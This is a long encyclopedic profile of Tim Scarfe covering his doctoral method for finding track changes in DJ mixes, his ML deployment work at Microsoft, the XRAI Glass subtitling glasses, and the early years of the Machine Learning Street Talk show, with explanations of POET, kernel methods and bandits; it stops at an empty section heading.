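# Tim Scarfe: from machine learning engineering to hosting Machine Learning Street Talk

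## Doctoral research at Royal Holloway: finding track changes in DJ mixes

Tim Scarfe is a British machine learning engineer who runs and hosts Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST), a long-form interview show on artificial intelligence research. The show began in 2020 and comes out as video and as a podcast. According to its podcast listing, it covers current affairs in AI, cognitive science, neuroscience and the philosophy of mind, and presents the field's main ideas "with the hype surgically removed". Keith Duggar, who holds a doctorate from MIT, appears regularly. During his own doctorate, Scarfe worked on how to find the point in a DJ's mix where one song gives way to the next.

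Royal Holloway, a college of the University of London, lists Scarfe among the doctoral graduates of its machine learning centre, with the year 2015 and a later job as a data scientist at Microsoft. The entry doesn't give a thesis title or supervisor, so the evidence for this period comes from his published papers. He wrote the two relevant ones with Yuri Kalnishkan and Wouter Koolen, and Koolen was later a guest on the show. They set out the basic method in *A long-range self-similarity approach to segmenting DJ mixed music streams* (2013), then refined it and tested it on a larger collection in *Segmentation of electronic dance music* (2014).

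### The problem

A DJ who plays dance music tries to make the transitions between tracks inaudible. The DJ matches the incoming track's tempo to the outgoing one's, lines up the drums, chooses adjacent tracks whose harmonies fit together, and smooths the remaining differences with an equaliser. The overlap can last any length of time. A listener who records a two-hour radio show can usually download the DJ's track list, but it gives the tracks in order without their start times. Volunteers work out the times by hand and share them on a website called CueNation as text files called cue sheets. Scarfe aimed to recover the times that a careful volunteer would have written down, given the recording and the number of tracks.

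The correct time for a track change is partly a matter of taste. Denis Goncharov, a leading CueNation contributor who marked up three of the four shows in the 2014 collection, told the researchers that he looks for the moment when the incoming track becomes the focus of attention. This is usually when the DJ cuts the old bass line and brings in the new one. Trance music moves in blocks of eight bars, which last 14 to 15 seconds at its usual tempo, so two competent listeners who choose different moments in the same transition may well differ by a whole block.

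### From sound to a table of costs

The program first reduces the recording to mono at 4,000 samples a second. This keeps frequencies up to 2,000 Hz, above which the harmonics of instruments are harder to see. The program then cuts the audio into equal, non-overlapping tiles, which are nine seconds long in the 2013 settings and three seconds long in the best settings of 2014. A Fourier transform turns each tile into a spectrum, a list of how strong the sound is at each frequency.

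Because the tiles are long, the spectrum is very finely divided, and two tiles from the same song can fail to match merely because their peaks fall in slightly different places. A filter that responds to edges in the spectrum widens the peaks until they overlap. The program then scales every list to length one and compares tiles by their cosine, which is the inner product of the two lists. Writing D(i) for the list that belongs to tile i, the dissimilarity of two tiles is

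S(i, j) = 1 − ⟨D(i), D(j)⟩

This value is zero for identical tiles and close to one for tiles with almost nothing in common. The values for all pairs of tiles form a table called a self-similarity matrix. Time runs along both edges, and a track shows up as a square block of low numbers on the diagonal.

The method doesn't use the drums, even though they are the most obvious thing in dance music. Scarfe and his co-authors tried features built on percussion, but found that the transitions then stood out as stronger blocks than the tracks themselves, because DJs use the drums to blend tracks.

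The next step puts a price on every stretch that might be a track. In the 2013 version, the cost of a track that runs from tile f to tile t is

C(f, t) = [sum of S(i, j) over all i and j from f to t] / √(t − f + 1)

A stretch that lies inside one song scores low, while one that straddles two songs scores high because it includes all the pairs that do not match. The researchers chose by experiment to divide each stretch's total by the square root of its length, which leaves a slight bias against long tracks. To avoid summing each block from scratch, the program adds the totals of the two blocks that are one tile shorter, subtracts the part they share, and adds the two corner cells that neither contains.

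### The cheapest split

What remains is to choose the boundaries so that the costs of the tracks add up to as little as possible. Trying every possibility is hopeless. A two-hour show with 25 tracks and one-second tiles has more than 10^59 possible splits, and limits on track length bring that down only to about 10^56. The way out is dynamic programming, which solves a large problem exactly by solving its overlapping smaller parts once and reusing the answers. Let V(i, t) be the lowest cost of dividing the first t tiles into i tracks. Then

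V(1, t) = C(1, t)

V(i, t) = min over s of [C(s, t) + V(i − 1, s − 1)]

Here s is the tile on which the last track starts. Wherever that is, the tiles before it must also be split in the best possible way, and the program has already worked out how. For the two-hour show, with tracks of up to 15 minutes, this takes at most about 160 million steps.

A small example, invented here as an illustration, shows the recursion at work. Six tiles hold three tracks: tiles 1 and 2 belong to track A, tiles 3 to 5 to track B, and tile 6 to track C. Two different tiles from the same track have dissimilarity 0.1, and tiles from different tracks 0.8. The cost of A alone is 0.2/√2 = 0.14, that of B alone is 0.6/√3 = 0.35, and that of C is zero, since a tile is identical to itself. The last of the three tracks can start on any tile from 3 to 6:

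| Last track | Its cost | Cheapest two-track split of the tiles before it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiles 3–6 | 2.70 | 0.00 | 2.70 |
| Tiles 4–6 | 1.96 | 0.14 | 2.10 |
| Tiles 5–6 | 1.13 | 0.28 | 1.41 |
| Tile 6 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The bottom row is the best option, and its 0.49 comes from splitting tiles 1 to 5 after tile 2 (0.14 + 0.35). Reading backwards therefore gives starts at tiles 6, 3 and 1, which is correct. The second-best option, at 1.41, splits the tiles into three pairs.

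An earlier method, which Jonathan Foote developed around 2000, also used a self-similarity matrix to find points of change in music. Foote slid a small checkerboard pattern along the diagonal and measured how well it fitted at each point. The fit is good where the sound just before the point resembles itself, the sound just after resembles itself, and the two differ. These measurements form a novelty curve, whose peaks are the proposed boundaries. A narrow pattern responds to passing events, such as a breakdown in the middle of a song, while a wide one responds only to slower changes. There is also no natural way to get exactly 21 peaks from the curve when the track list has 21 tracks. Scarfe's method instead assesses whole candidate tracks and uses the known number of tracks, but it never directly measures the contrast between neighbours. One bad decision can spread in his method, because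 an extra track early in the show pushes the later ones out of line with their names.

As its inventors pointed out, the 2013 cost function penalised differences within a track, even though many songs have a middle section unlike the rest. In 2014 they rescaled the matrix so that similar pairs could count as a reward and dissimilar ones as a penalty, and added further cost tables. One favours stretches that are roughly mirror-symmetric in time, as dance tracks often are. Another detects a sound that stays the same over many tiles, and a third detects a passage that returns later in altered form. A bell curve over track lengths discourages implausible lengths. They chose the weights on six training shows using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and varies the best settings found so far.

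### How accurate it was

In the 2013 test on 288 shows, the boundaries were off by an average of 38.6 seconds, compared with 112.2 seconds for boundaries spaced evenly through the show. About 85% were within 30 seconds of the boundary a person had marked, compared with 22% for even spacing.

The 2014 collection had 339 shows, with about 641 hours of music and 6,757 tracks. Most of the shows came from three trance radio programmes: *A State of Trance*, *Magic Island* and *Trance Around the World*. The other 36 were mixes by Mikael Lindgren, who also wrote their cue sheets and so presumably knew where the tracks changed.

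Scarfe and colleagues measured how much people disagree about track times to estimate how accurate a program could be. They took episodes of *A State of Trance* for which at least three people had independently written cue sheets, and compared each time with the median for that track. The standard deviation was 9.13 seconds, with small clusters of disagreement at one and two blocks of eight bars. This is a rough benchmark because it excludes differences of more than 100 seconds and comes from the show that turned out to be the hardest of the four to segment.

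With the number of tracks given, and the settings tuned for the lowest mean error, the errors in seconds were these (every row also includes the bell curve):

| Costs in use | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 7 | 23.7 | 62.1 |
| Symmetry | 9 | 19.0 | 46.3 |
| Unchanging sound | 12 | 42.9 | 102.8 |
| Returning passages | 12 | 37.5 | 83.3 |
| All together | 7 | 17.6 | 47.9 |

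Tuning for the median instead gave the full mixture a median error of 6 seconds and a mean of 17.4. The typical boundary was about as accurate as one could ask, given how people differ on where tracks change. The mean was much higher because a minority of boundaries were badly wrong. The extra costs reduced the number of these large errors without changing the typical timing. *Trance Around the World* was the easiest programme, with a mean error of 8.9 seconds, while *A State of Trance* stayed at about 25.

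In these figures, the symmetry cost alone looks nearly as good as the whole mixture, but its mean error rose to 61 seconds when the search aimed at the median, which suggests that six training shows were too few to settle the parameters. Better costs also don't account for all of the fall in mean error from 38.6 seconds in 2013 to 17.6 in 2014. For the 2014 test, the researchers cut tracks shorter than three minutes from the radio shows, because most of these were introductions or voice-overs. In 2013, leaving out the shows with such short tracks had already lowered the mean to 20.2 seconds.

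They also calculated a confidence for each boundary. They gave every possible split a weight that shrinks exponentially with its cost. The confidence that the eighth track, for example, starts on a given tile is the share of the total weight that belongs to splits in which it does. The same kind of recursion computes this share, with sums in place of the minimum. Confidence fell towards the middle of a show when the program used the plain sum, but much less so with the full mixture.

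Scarfe's method clearly beat Foote's only when it was given the number of tracks, which is the case it was designed for. Without the track list, the program can estimate the number by trying each candidate, dividing the lowest total cost by that number, and keeping the candidate with the smallest result. This was right for 155 of the 339 shows (45.7%). The researchers also improved Foote's method by requiring a minimum distance between peaks, and that version was right for 151 shows (44.5%). Dividing the length of the show by the average length of a track was right for 11.5%. Without the track list, the improved Foote method placed the boundaries slightly better than Scarfe's on everything except Lindgren's mixes, where the number of tracks varied most.

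The method was also quick, processing a two-hour show in less than two seconds on an ordinary computer, not counting the conversion from MP3. Scarfe and his co-authors put the code on GitHub and suggested that the streaming service SoundCloud might use a similar method to mark the tracks in its players.

### Later work on DJ mixes

Later researchers cited the 2014 paper mostly for its data and its measurement of human disagreement. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2020), in *A Computational Analysis of Real-World DJ Mixes using Mix-To-Track Subsequence Alignment*, used the nine-second figure as evidence that even people find it hard to place the best boundary. They took a different approach, matching 1,557 mixes against the original recordings of the tracks. This requires having the originals, but besides boundary times it shows where each track fades in and out and how far the DJ changed its speed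 or key. Their best single estimate of the boundaries had a median error of 11.4 seconds. That is larger than Scarfe's, but they tested on other mixes, with times supplied by users of a different website, so comparing the two figures doesn't show which method is better. They also found that annotators most often put the boundary near the point where the old track has gone completely, after the midpoint of the transition.

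*DJ Mix Transcription with Multi-Pass Non-Negative Matrix Factorization* (André, Fourer and Schwarz, 2024) covers finding boundaries as one item in a survey of related work. Its own method starts from known tracks and reconstructs what the DJ did with them, including loops, jumps and volume changes. Other researchers now build systems that make the mixes. In the tests for *DJustify* (2026), listeners scored transitions between the same pairs of tracks, some planned by an AI system and others mixed by a professional DJ.

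## Industry work at Microsoft and XRAI Glass

At Microsoft, Scarfe worked on models that customers meant to use in their daily operations, whereas his earlier program for DJ mixes ran on finished recordings and no business depended on its answers. In December 2018 the host of Data Science in Production (2018), a podcast about putting trained models to use, introduced him and his colleague Tempest van Schaik as "Machine Learning Engineers for Microsoft". Royal Holloway's list of graduates describes him as a data scientist at Microsoft. The two jobs overlap, but a data scientist mainly analyses data and builds models, while a machine learning engineer also has to keep the models working inside other software. Neither source gives the dates he joined or left Microsoft, or names an earlier employer.

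Scarfe and van Schaik belonged to Microsoft's Commercial Software Engineering team, which appears to have been later renamed Industry Solutions Engineering. According to a job advertisement on the careers site Flexa, Industry Solutions Engineering staff write code alongside the customer's engineers and turn whatever may help other customers into reusable designs and open-source software.

### The Confused.com project

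Confused.com is a British website that compares insurance quotes. Scarfe and van Schaik's team designed, built and deployed a deep neural network for it in three one-week sprints, according to the host of Data Science In Production, who interviewed the two engineers at Microsoft's offices in Paddington, London. The pair also presented the project at Future Decoded, a Microsoft conference, in a 2018 talk called "Building deployable and updateable deep-learning: the Confused.com journey".

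Three weeks is quick, but the host's written account doesn't include the network's accuracy, what it predicted or how long Confused.com used it. The title of the talk suggests that the engineers thought the difficulty lay in what happens to a network after training, since both of its adjectives concern that stage. Microsoft was promoting the same idea to its customers that autumn. Its *Getting AI/ML and DevOps working better together* (2018) recommended combining machine learning with DevOps, the practice of developing and operating software as one continuous job, with automated tests and releases.

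### What deployment adds to training

The simplest kind of deep network, and one of the topics of the interview, is the fully connected network. It consists of layers, each of which turns a list of numbers x into a new list h:

h = g(Wx + b)

Here W is a table of weights, b is a list of offsets, and g is a simple fixed function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training finds the values of W and b for every layer. The result is a file of numbers and some code that together give good predictions on the computer of the person who trained the model. Keras, a Python library that Scarfe and van Schaik discussed, makes this part fairly easy. They also discussed tools for the later stages, though the host's notes don't show which tools the team used for Confused.com.

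The first danger is that the live system prepares its inputs differently from the training code. Suppose a network uses drivers' ages. The training code subtracts the average age, 45, and divides by 15, so a 60-year-old driver's age enters the network as 1. If the website's programmers leave out this step, the network receives 60 instead. It still returns a prediction, which may look plausible, and reports no error. Engineers therefore keep the preparation code with the model and run a few known cases through the whole system to check that the answers match those from training.

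Testing a model is also harder than testing ordinary software because even a good model gets some cases wrong, so a single mistake doesn't prove that anything is broken. Engineers usually test the surrounding code in the ordinary way and judge the model by its error rate on data it wasn't trained on. A new version should normally do at least as well as the one it replaces, and respond fast enough for a customer waiting for a web page. The podcast's host evidently thought that practice was unsettled in 2018, and asked listeners to write in about how they tested their models.

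Version control, which records every change to a program so that a team can return to an earlier state, also needs extending, because the same training code produces a different model when the data or settings change. To reproduce a model, a team has to know which code, data and settings produced it. Keeping these records with the model files is called model management, and it also lets engineers go back to the previous model when a new one has problems.

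Some of the difficulty comes from working habits. On another customer project, Microsoft engineers found that the data scientists were used to developing models alone. The engineers gave them a separate repository for prototypes. It restricted changes to protected branches and had only a few automatic checks, which looked for untidy code and for passwords or other secrets included by accident. The engineers wanted to introduce some discipline without slowing the early experiments.

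The next step is packaging, because a model that works with one version of a library may fail or behave differently with another. Docker, one of the tools in the interview, puts the program and the libraries it needs into a container, which runs in much the same way on a laptop as on a server. Kubernetes manages many containers at once, and can start more copies when traffic rises and replace those that fail. Microsoft's Azure DevOps can run the tests and release a new version whenever someone changes the code.

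The last part of the job has no natural end, because the world keeps changing after the model is trained. In a separate project at Confused.com, for example, the technology consultancy BJSS built a system that checks for two kinds of change. Data drift means that the inputs no longer look like the earlier ones, perhaps because younger drivers have started to use the site. Model drift means that the predictions have become less accurate. Data drift can show up immediately, but a loss of accuracy shows only once the true outcomes are known. When either check fails, the system alerts the responsible team, which may retrain the model and deploy a new version. If the first deployment required a lot of manual work, the team has to repeat it for every update, so it makes sense to plan for updates from the start.

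Scarfe brought his interest in ML DevOps to Machine Learning Street Talk, which he started in 2020, two years before XRAI Glass existed. An early description of the show lists "ML DevOps" as a topic, alongside AI ethics.

### Scarfe's part in XRAI Glass

XRAI Glass makes software that turns speech into subtitles and displays them on augmented-reality glasses, over the wearer's view of the world. Its founder and chief executive, Dan Scarfe, previously ran a company that moved businesses' computer systems to the cloud. He had the idea for XRAI Glass at a family gathering in December 2021, when his 96-year-old grandfather could no longer hear well enough to join in.

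The evidence for Tim Scarfe's involvement in XRAI Glass comes from Dan. Bex Burn-Callander interviewed Dan and his co-founder Mitchell Feldman for *The pain and passion behind product development*, an episode of a podcast by the software company Sage, just after Apple announced its Vision Pro headset in June 2023. Dan said that one of XRAI Glass's two main technical founders was his brother, who runs Machine Learning Street Talk. He didn't name his brother, but the description identifies Tim as that co-founder. Neither Dan nor Feldman said what Tim's job title was, which parts of the software he built or how long he stayed, and press coverage of the company concentrates on Dan.

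The company had seven founders. They incorporated it in May 2022, according to CRN's *Meet the former Microsoft reseller boss revolutionising life*, but Stanford Social Innovation Review gives the founding date as July 2022. The company announced its product that July, and Ní Chúláin (2022) covered it for the broadcaster Euronews in *New AR glasses allow deaf people to ‘see’ conversations*.

### How the subtitles work

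By default the app uses the phone's microphone, as Reviewed reported from the CES technology show in 2023, but it also accepts external Bluetooth microphones. The app sends the sound over the internet to a speech recognition service, receives text in return and displays it on the phone or the glasses. In 2023 the services came from Amazon, Microsoft and Deepgram, so XRAI had not trained a speech recogniser of its own. "Fundamentally we bundle, we are an integrator," Dan Scarfe told Burn-Callander.

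The bundling took more work than the founders had expected. They built the app with Unity, a program for making video games, which redraws the picture about 25 times a second. Meanwhile, the app has to capture sound, send it to the cloud and display the returned text, all in less than a second. It also has to work with several makes of glasses and more than one recognition service, so the number of combinations to support grows quickly.

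A separate step, called diarization, works out who is speaking. It is related to the problem in Scarfe's doctoral papers, because both require a program to find where one source of sound gives way to another. The program for DJ mixes could examine a whole two-hour show before placing any boundaries. Live subtitles have to appear before the conversation moves on, but the system needs enough audio of each voice to tell it from the others.

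A WIRED reviewer described a demonstration of an early version in an article that The Broodle reposted. The words were fairly accurate and appeared after a slight delay, but the speaker labels took longer. Noise was the more serious problem. Feldman insisted on a quiet place for the demonstration and acknowledged that the software didn't work well with background noise or several people talking at once. Many people with hearing loss most need help in cafés and group conversations. Dan Scarfe later told CRN that, after months of work on the sound, the software still had trouble on railway platforms with public announcements.

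The early glasses were chunky, had tinted lenses and needed a cable to an Android phone. They cost £399.99 in Britain, according to Optometry Today's *Smart glasses provide real-time captioning to conversations* (2022). The app could recognise speech without the cloud, but less accurately. Paul Mealy, then the chief product officer, conceded in Equal Entry's *Accessibility Virtual Reality* that the software was "at the mercy of the hardware we run on".

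### From an app to its own glasses

About 1,000 people signed up for the 2022 pilot, and dozens of them bought glasses to take part. A year later the company had 5,000 users. Dan Scarfe said in *Former Microsoft MSP boss Dan Scarfe on 'terrifying' new life* (Woodburn, 2024) that XRAI had only just begun to bill customers after two years. He also worried about waking up to an announcement from OpenAI that would destroy the business overnight. Companies that build on other firms' models do face this risk, since the suppliers can add a similar feature themselves.

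By then XRAI had moved into translation. A user picks two languages, and the software detects which one is being spoken and shows subtitles in the other. In The Glow Up's *Breaking Down Communication Barriers Across Hearing Loss and Languages*, Dan Scarfe explained that spoken translation roughly doubles the length of a conversation because each person has to wait for the translation to be read out, whereas people can read subtitles while the other person is still talking.

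The founders had decided not to make hardware, but changed their minds because some customers in their seventies or eighties struggled to order video-game glasses from one company, install an app from another and connect the two. By February 2025, when Dan Scarfe spoke to Sulaiman (2025) for *Subtitles for real life*, XRAI was selling its own glasses, the AR1, which have two buttons and need no phone or cable. The app still worked with other makes of glasses, and on a phone alone.

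XRAI was also testing XRAI Stream, a version for theatres and other venues. It runs on a computer backstage, takes sound from up to 64 microphones and sends subtitles to the audience's phones and glasses. When each actor has a microphone, the system can identify the speaker by audio channel, which avoids much of the trouble with noise and speaker labels. Some events had already used it, although Dan Scarfe described the theatre work as at an early stage. XRAI also offered a version that businesses could install in their own cloud if they didn't want to send confidential conversations through its systems.

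The company's position in 2026 is less clear. Pulse's *AI Glasses Caption the World in Real Time for the Deaf* is undated, but it probably came out after Dan Scarfe spoke to The Glow Up, since he mentioned 140 languages and it lists up to 300. It gives the price of the latest glasses as £699. An undated company listing by MaRS, an innovation centre in Toronto, places XRAI Glass in nearby Mississauga, describes it as a health-focused start-up, and includes medical appointments and pharmacy visits among the uses for its subtitles.

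## The founding of Machine Learning Street Talk, 2020 to 2022

Scarfe started the show with Connor Shorten and Yannic Kilcher, and all three already made YouTube videos about machine learning. Scarfe had a channel called Machine Learning Dojo, Shorten ran Henry AI Labs, and Kilcher explained new research papers on a channel under his own name. Charlie You (2020), in *Yannic Kilcher*, introduced Kilcher in November 2020 as a doctoral candidate at ETH Zurich. The three published their first episode, *Exploring Open-Ended Algorithms* (Machine Learning Street Talk, 2020), on 24 April 2020. It lasted 73 minutes and had four guests, including Keith Duggar.

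The notes for that episode give no reason why the three began working together, but Kilcher has explained why he started his own channel. In an online question session, Weights & Biases' *AMA with Yannic Kilcher, ML & AI Content Creator*, he wrote that making videos forced him to clarify his thoughts. He had to read some obscure papers anyway, and thought the videos might help others who had to read them. He saw plenty on YouTube for beginners and plenty of conference talks for researchers, but little in between. He never imagined having more than 20 subscribers. Scarfe discussed why he runs the show in a January 2021 episode with Kenneth Stanley, in a chapter on how he applies Stanley's ideas to his own life. Stanley argues that people rarely reach ambitious goals by aiming directly at them, and do better to follow whatever seems interesting.

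The hosts hadn't settled on a format. Of the first seven episodes, four were discussions and three were interviews. In May 2020, Machine Learning Street Talk asked listeners whether the chat was too technical, and whether they preferred group discussions, expert interviews or conversations between the three hosts. When the hosts discussed a talk on energy-based models by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, they admitted that they hadn't heard of such models before.

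### POET: inventing problems along with their solutions

The first episode was about POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, which Rui Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019 and extended in 2020. Most machine learning starts with a task that a person has chosen, whereas POET makes up its own. Its tasks are obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker, and each course has its own walker. The program repeats three steps:

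1. It copies some of the courses with random changes, such as wider gaps or rougher ground. It keeps a new course only if the existing walkers find it neither trivial nor hopeless, and it favours courses unlike those it already has.
2. It trains each walker on its own course for a while.
3. It tries the walkers on one another's courses, and replaces a course's walker if a visitor does better.

The swaps help because training can get stuck. A walker on flat ground may settle into a shuffling crouch that works well enough, and small changes to its gait only make it slower. On a course with tree stumps, it has to stand up and lift its legs. If it then returns to flat ground, its new gait may easily beat the shuffle. Training on the hardest course from the start often fails because the early attempts all score about equally badly, so the program can't use the scores to find improvements.

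The hosts argued that it can be better to let the machine choose the order of the lessons, since the best order may be counterintuitive. They compared POET's branching tree of challenges with natural evolution, which produced human intelligence as a side effect, and asked whether such algorithms would be the next big thing in machine learning. The comparison overstates what POET does, because its walkers only get better at walking, on terrain the program can generate. The 2020 version widened the range of terrain and changed how the program tests whether a course is new. It compares how the walkers rank on each course, so two courses that look different count as similar if the walkers rank in the same order on both.

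### Bengio on consciousness

On 22 May 2020 the three hosts spent two and a half hours discussing a keynote that Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, had given at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Bengio borrowed the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1 thinking, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2 thinking, which is slow and deliberate and which people can put into words. Neural networks were good at System 1 tasks such as recognising faces, and Bengio wanted to build in assumptions that would help them learn System 2 tasks as well.

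One assumption comes from conscious thought, which seems to deal with only a few things at a time. Attention picks out a handful of high-level variables, and a thought links them, as in "the glass fell because the cat pushed it". If knowledge of the world has this form, the probability of any complete state of affairs breaks up into small factors:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) ∝ f₁(x₁, x₄) · f₂(x₂, x₃, x₇) · …

This is a sparse factor graph, which can need far fewer entries than a full table of probabilities. A full table for 20 yes-or-no variables has 1,048,576 entries, but 30 factors with three variables each have only 240 in total.

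Bengio also assumed that an event usually changes only a few of the high-level variables. Switching off a lamp changes almost every pixel in a camera's image of a room, but only one high-level variable, whether the lamp is on. A system that has found the right variables should therefore need few examples to adapt to a change, and can use such changes to work out what causes what. It should also handle new combinations of familiar ideas, an ability researchers call systematic generalisation. For example, a person who has never seen a purple giraffe still understands the phrase.

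The hosts spent about 17 minutes comparing Bengio's theory with symbolic AI, in which programmers write the symbols and rules by hand. Bengio wanted networks to learn them from data, but it was unclear whether they would do so without much more built-in structure than he proposed. His theory covers what conscious thought does with information and does not address why being conscious feels like anything.

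### Kernel methods

On 18 September 2020, Scarfe and Kilcher asked Alex Stenlake to explain kernel methods, which were popular before deep learning took over. A kernel is a function that measures how alike two inputs are, and that equals the inner product of two longer lists of features:

k(x, y) = ⟨φ(x), φ(y)⟩

The trick is that a program can compute the left side without writing out the lists on the right. For single numbers, take k(x, y) = (xy + 1)². The matching list is φ(x) = (x², √2·x, 1). With x = 2 and y = 3, the kernel gives 7² = 49, and the inner product gives 36 + 12 + 1 = 49. A method that could previously fit only straight lines can now fit curves, simply by using this kernel in place of the ordinary product. Another common choice is the radial basis function, or RBF:

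k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

Here the feature list is infinitely long, because the exponential expands into an endless series, yet the kernel takes no longer to compute.

Searching for the best function in an infinite space sounds hopeless, but the representer theorem makes it manageable. For a large class of problems, the best function is a weighted sum of comparisons with the n training examples:

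f(x) = α₁k(x₁, x) + … + αₙk(xₙ, x)

The program only has to find n weights. Kernel ridge regression computes them with a single formula, α = (K + λI)⁻¹y, where K is the table of kernel values for every pair of examples, I is the identity matrix, y holds the correct answers and λ sets the penalty on complicated functions. The self-similarity matrix in Scarfe's doctoral work was a similar table, built from inner products, the simplest kernel.

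The table's size is also a weakness, since it has a million entries for 1,000 examples and a trillion for a million examples. The engineer also chooses in advance what counts as similar, whereas a neural network learns useful features from the data. Kernels are therefore better suited to small problems, where there may not be enough data to learn good features.

The hosts returned to the subject in December 2020, when they discussed a paper by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos. Domingos argued that every model trained by gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, is approximately a kernel machine. In February 2021 they asked Domingos about gradient descent and kernels.

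### New hosts and longer preparation

By then the hosts had changed. The last episode to list Shorten in its notes appeared on 24 June 2020. Duggar returned on 7 September to discuss the British government's attempt to standardise school exam grades, and soon became Scarfe's regular co-interviewer. Stenlake also joined several panels after his episode on kernels. An early description of the podcast lists Kilcher, Scarfe and Duggar as managers of the Machine Learning Street Talk channel, but not Shorten.

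Kilcher left more gradually. He had finished his doctorate by 2021, and he told the audience at the question session that he worked as chief technology officer of DeepJudge during the day and spent most of his free time on his own channel. His name last appears in the notes as a panelist on 22 February 2022. He and Shorten may both have appeared after these dates, since many of the notes don't list a panel.

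The hosts also began to interview people whose work they had earlier discussed without them:

| Researcher | Hosts discuss the work | Researcher appears as a guest |
|---|---|---|
| Kenneth Stanley | April 2020 | January 2021 |
| François Chollet | June 2020 | April 2021 |
| Pedro Domingos | December 2020 | February 2021 |
| Yann LeCun | May 2020 | January 2022 |
| Yoshua Bengio | May 2020 | February 2022 |

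These interviews took more preparation. Scarfe often opened with a separately recorded explanation of the guest's work, and the hosts added commentary and comic sketches. The conversation with Robert Lange, a doctoral student, began four minutes into a July 2020 episode, but in the Stanley episode six months later the main conversation began after 75 minutes. A February 2021 episode on Bonsai, Microsoft's platform for reinforcement learning, combined a new panel discussion with an interview from January 2020, before the show existed. The hosts stated that the episode contained only personal opinions and no confidential Microsoft information, which suggests that Scarfe still had ties to the company. By 2022 they were releasing simpler interviews, labeled "Unplugged", alongside the elaborate productions.

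### Saba on language and Koolen on bandits

Walid Saba, a veteran researcher in language understanding, appeared on 4 November 2020 and argued that systems trained only on text would never understand language. According to Saba, people leave out whatever they expect the listener to know. For example, a shop assistant might say, "The red jacket at the counter wants a refund." Jackets can't want anything, so the listener understands that the assistant means the person wearing it. This requires knowing what kinds of thing exist and what each can do, which Saba calls a typed ontology. In his view, no amount of text can teach a machine to supply the missing words, because they are not in the text.

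The last step of the argument is weak, because a fact that one speaker omits may be stated by another, and a model trained on billions of sentences can combine what they say. The hosts pressed Saba on this point, asking why systems seemed to improve as their builders wrote fewer rules. Four days later they released a discussion with Connor Leahy that had a chapter called "GPT-3, we have changed our minds". Later results count against Saba's prediction. He had cited the Winograd schema challenge, which tests whether a machine can tell what a pronoun refers to when grammar alone doesn't settle it. When he returned in March 2022, the reading list included a paper called *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. He could still reply that passing the test isn't the same as understanding, but by then the argument was less about what machines could do than about how to interpret their success.

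Wouter Koolen, Scarfe's former co-author, appeared on the show on 20 November to explain multi-armed bandits, a problem named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines, or arms, with unknown average payouts and learns about each only by playing it. In the usual version, the gambler wants to win as much as possible while playing, so must balance trying new arms against playing the best one found so far. Koolen studies pure exploration, where winnings don't matter and the gambler tries to identify the best arm as quickly as possible, with at most a small probability δ of being wrong.

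If the best two arms differ by an average of Δ, the number of plays needed grows roughly as

(1/Δ²) · log(1/δ)

Halving the difference therefore quadruples the number of plays, while cutting the risk of error from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 only doubles it. A good method plays the closest rivals most often and stops as soon as the evidence for the leader is strong enough. The formula is most reliable when δ is tiny. At the confidence levels used in practice, factors it ignores can determine which method is faster, and Koolen and the hosts spent part of the interview discussing this gap between theory and practice.

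### Bengio as a guest, and the first sponsor

Bengio's own interview came 21 months after the hosts had discussed his keynote. He talked about GFlowNets, or generative flow networks, which he hoped would help machines to reason abstractly. A GFlowNet builds something step by step, such as a molecule, and learns to produce each finished object x with a probability proportional to its score R(x):

P(x) = R(x) / (sum of all the scores)

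If three molecules score 1, 3 and 6, a trained network produces them 10%, 30% and 60% of the time, while an ordinary optimiser would always choose the third. Variety is useful when the score is only a rough estimate, because a chemist would rather test several promising molecules than rely on one that may fail.

The notes for the interview open with an announcement that Weights and Biases, which makes tools for machine learning developers, was sponsoring the show. The same announcement first appeared with the LeCun interview on 4 January 2022, and it is the earliest mention of a sponsor in the episode notes. Links to Patreon, where listeners can give money, had appeared in September 2021. By March 2022 the hosts were inviting other sponsors to get in touch.

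In June they interviewed Lukas Biewald, the chief executive of Weights and Biases, about the company's products, competitors and sponsorship of YouTube channels. They said the company hadn't paid for the interview, but it had begun sponsoring the show five months earlier.

### Noam Chomsky

*MLST #78*, released on 8 July 2022, took the prepared format furthest. It runs for three hours and 37 minutes, and the interview with the linguist Noam Chomsky starts more than two and a half hours in. Scarfe, Duggar and Saba, who had by then joined the panel, first worked through several papers, including a 1988 critique of neural networks by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", and argued that nothing in the design of a neural network guarantees this. Bengio had raised the same problem, known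 as systematic generalisation, in his keynote.

Chomsky answered questions on large language models, universal grammar and the limits of human understanding. His argument about those limits starts with Galileo and Descartes, who thought of the world as a machine whose parts push one another, which people can grasp intuitively. Newton's gravity acts across empty space without contact, so scientists had to give up on understanding the world itself and settle for theories they could understand. According to the YouTube description of *The Ghost in the Machine and the Limits of Human Understanding* (2022), Chomsky suggests that the human mind may have biological limits, as other animals' minds do. The history of gravity makes this plausible, but it doesn't show which problems, if any, lie beyond those limits.

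One chapter of the introduction, nearly ten minutes long, is titled "We deep-faked Chomsky". The video's description links to an "original corrupt recording", and viewers thanked the hosts for saving the interview, so the hosts probably used an artificial copy of Chomsky's voice to repair the damaged audio.

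## Machine Learning Street Talk since 2023: business, audience and AI risk

Around mid-2022, Machine Learning Street Talk presented Scarfe and Duggar as running the show together, with Kilcher as the regular. Its current description names only Scarfe as running it. By mid-November 2026 the feed held 273 episodes. Scarfe conducted all five interviews released between 30 September and 2 November, which ran from 47 to 97 minutes, less than half the length of the Chomsky production. One of the five still uses the prepared format. It is a documentary about Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check. The film centres on Scarfe's conversation with Kevin Hartnett, who wrote a book about Lean, and also features several people who make or use the language. Duggar sometimes interviews guests himself, as he did with Brad Carson in May 2026.

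### Members, sponsors and partners

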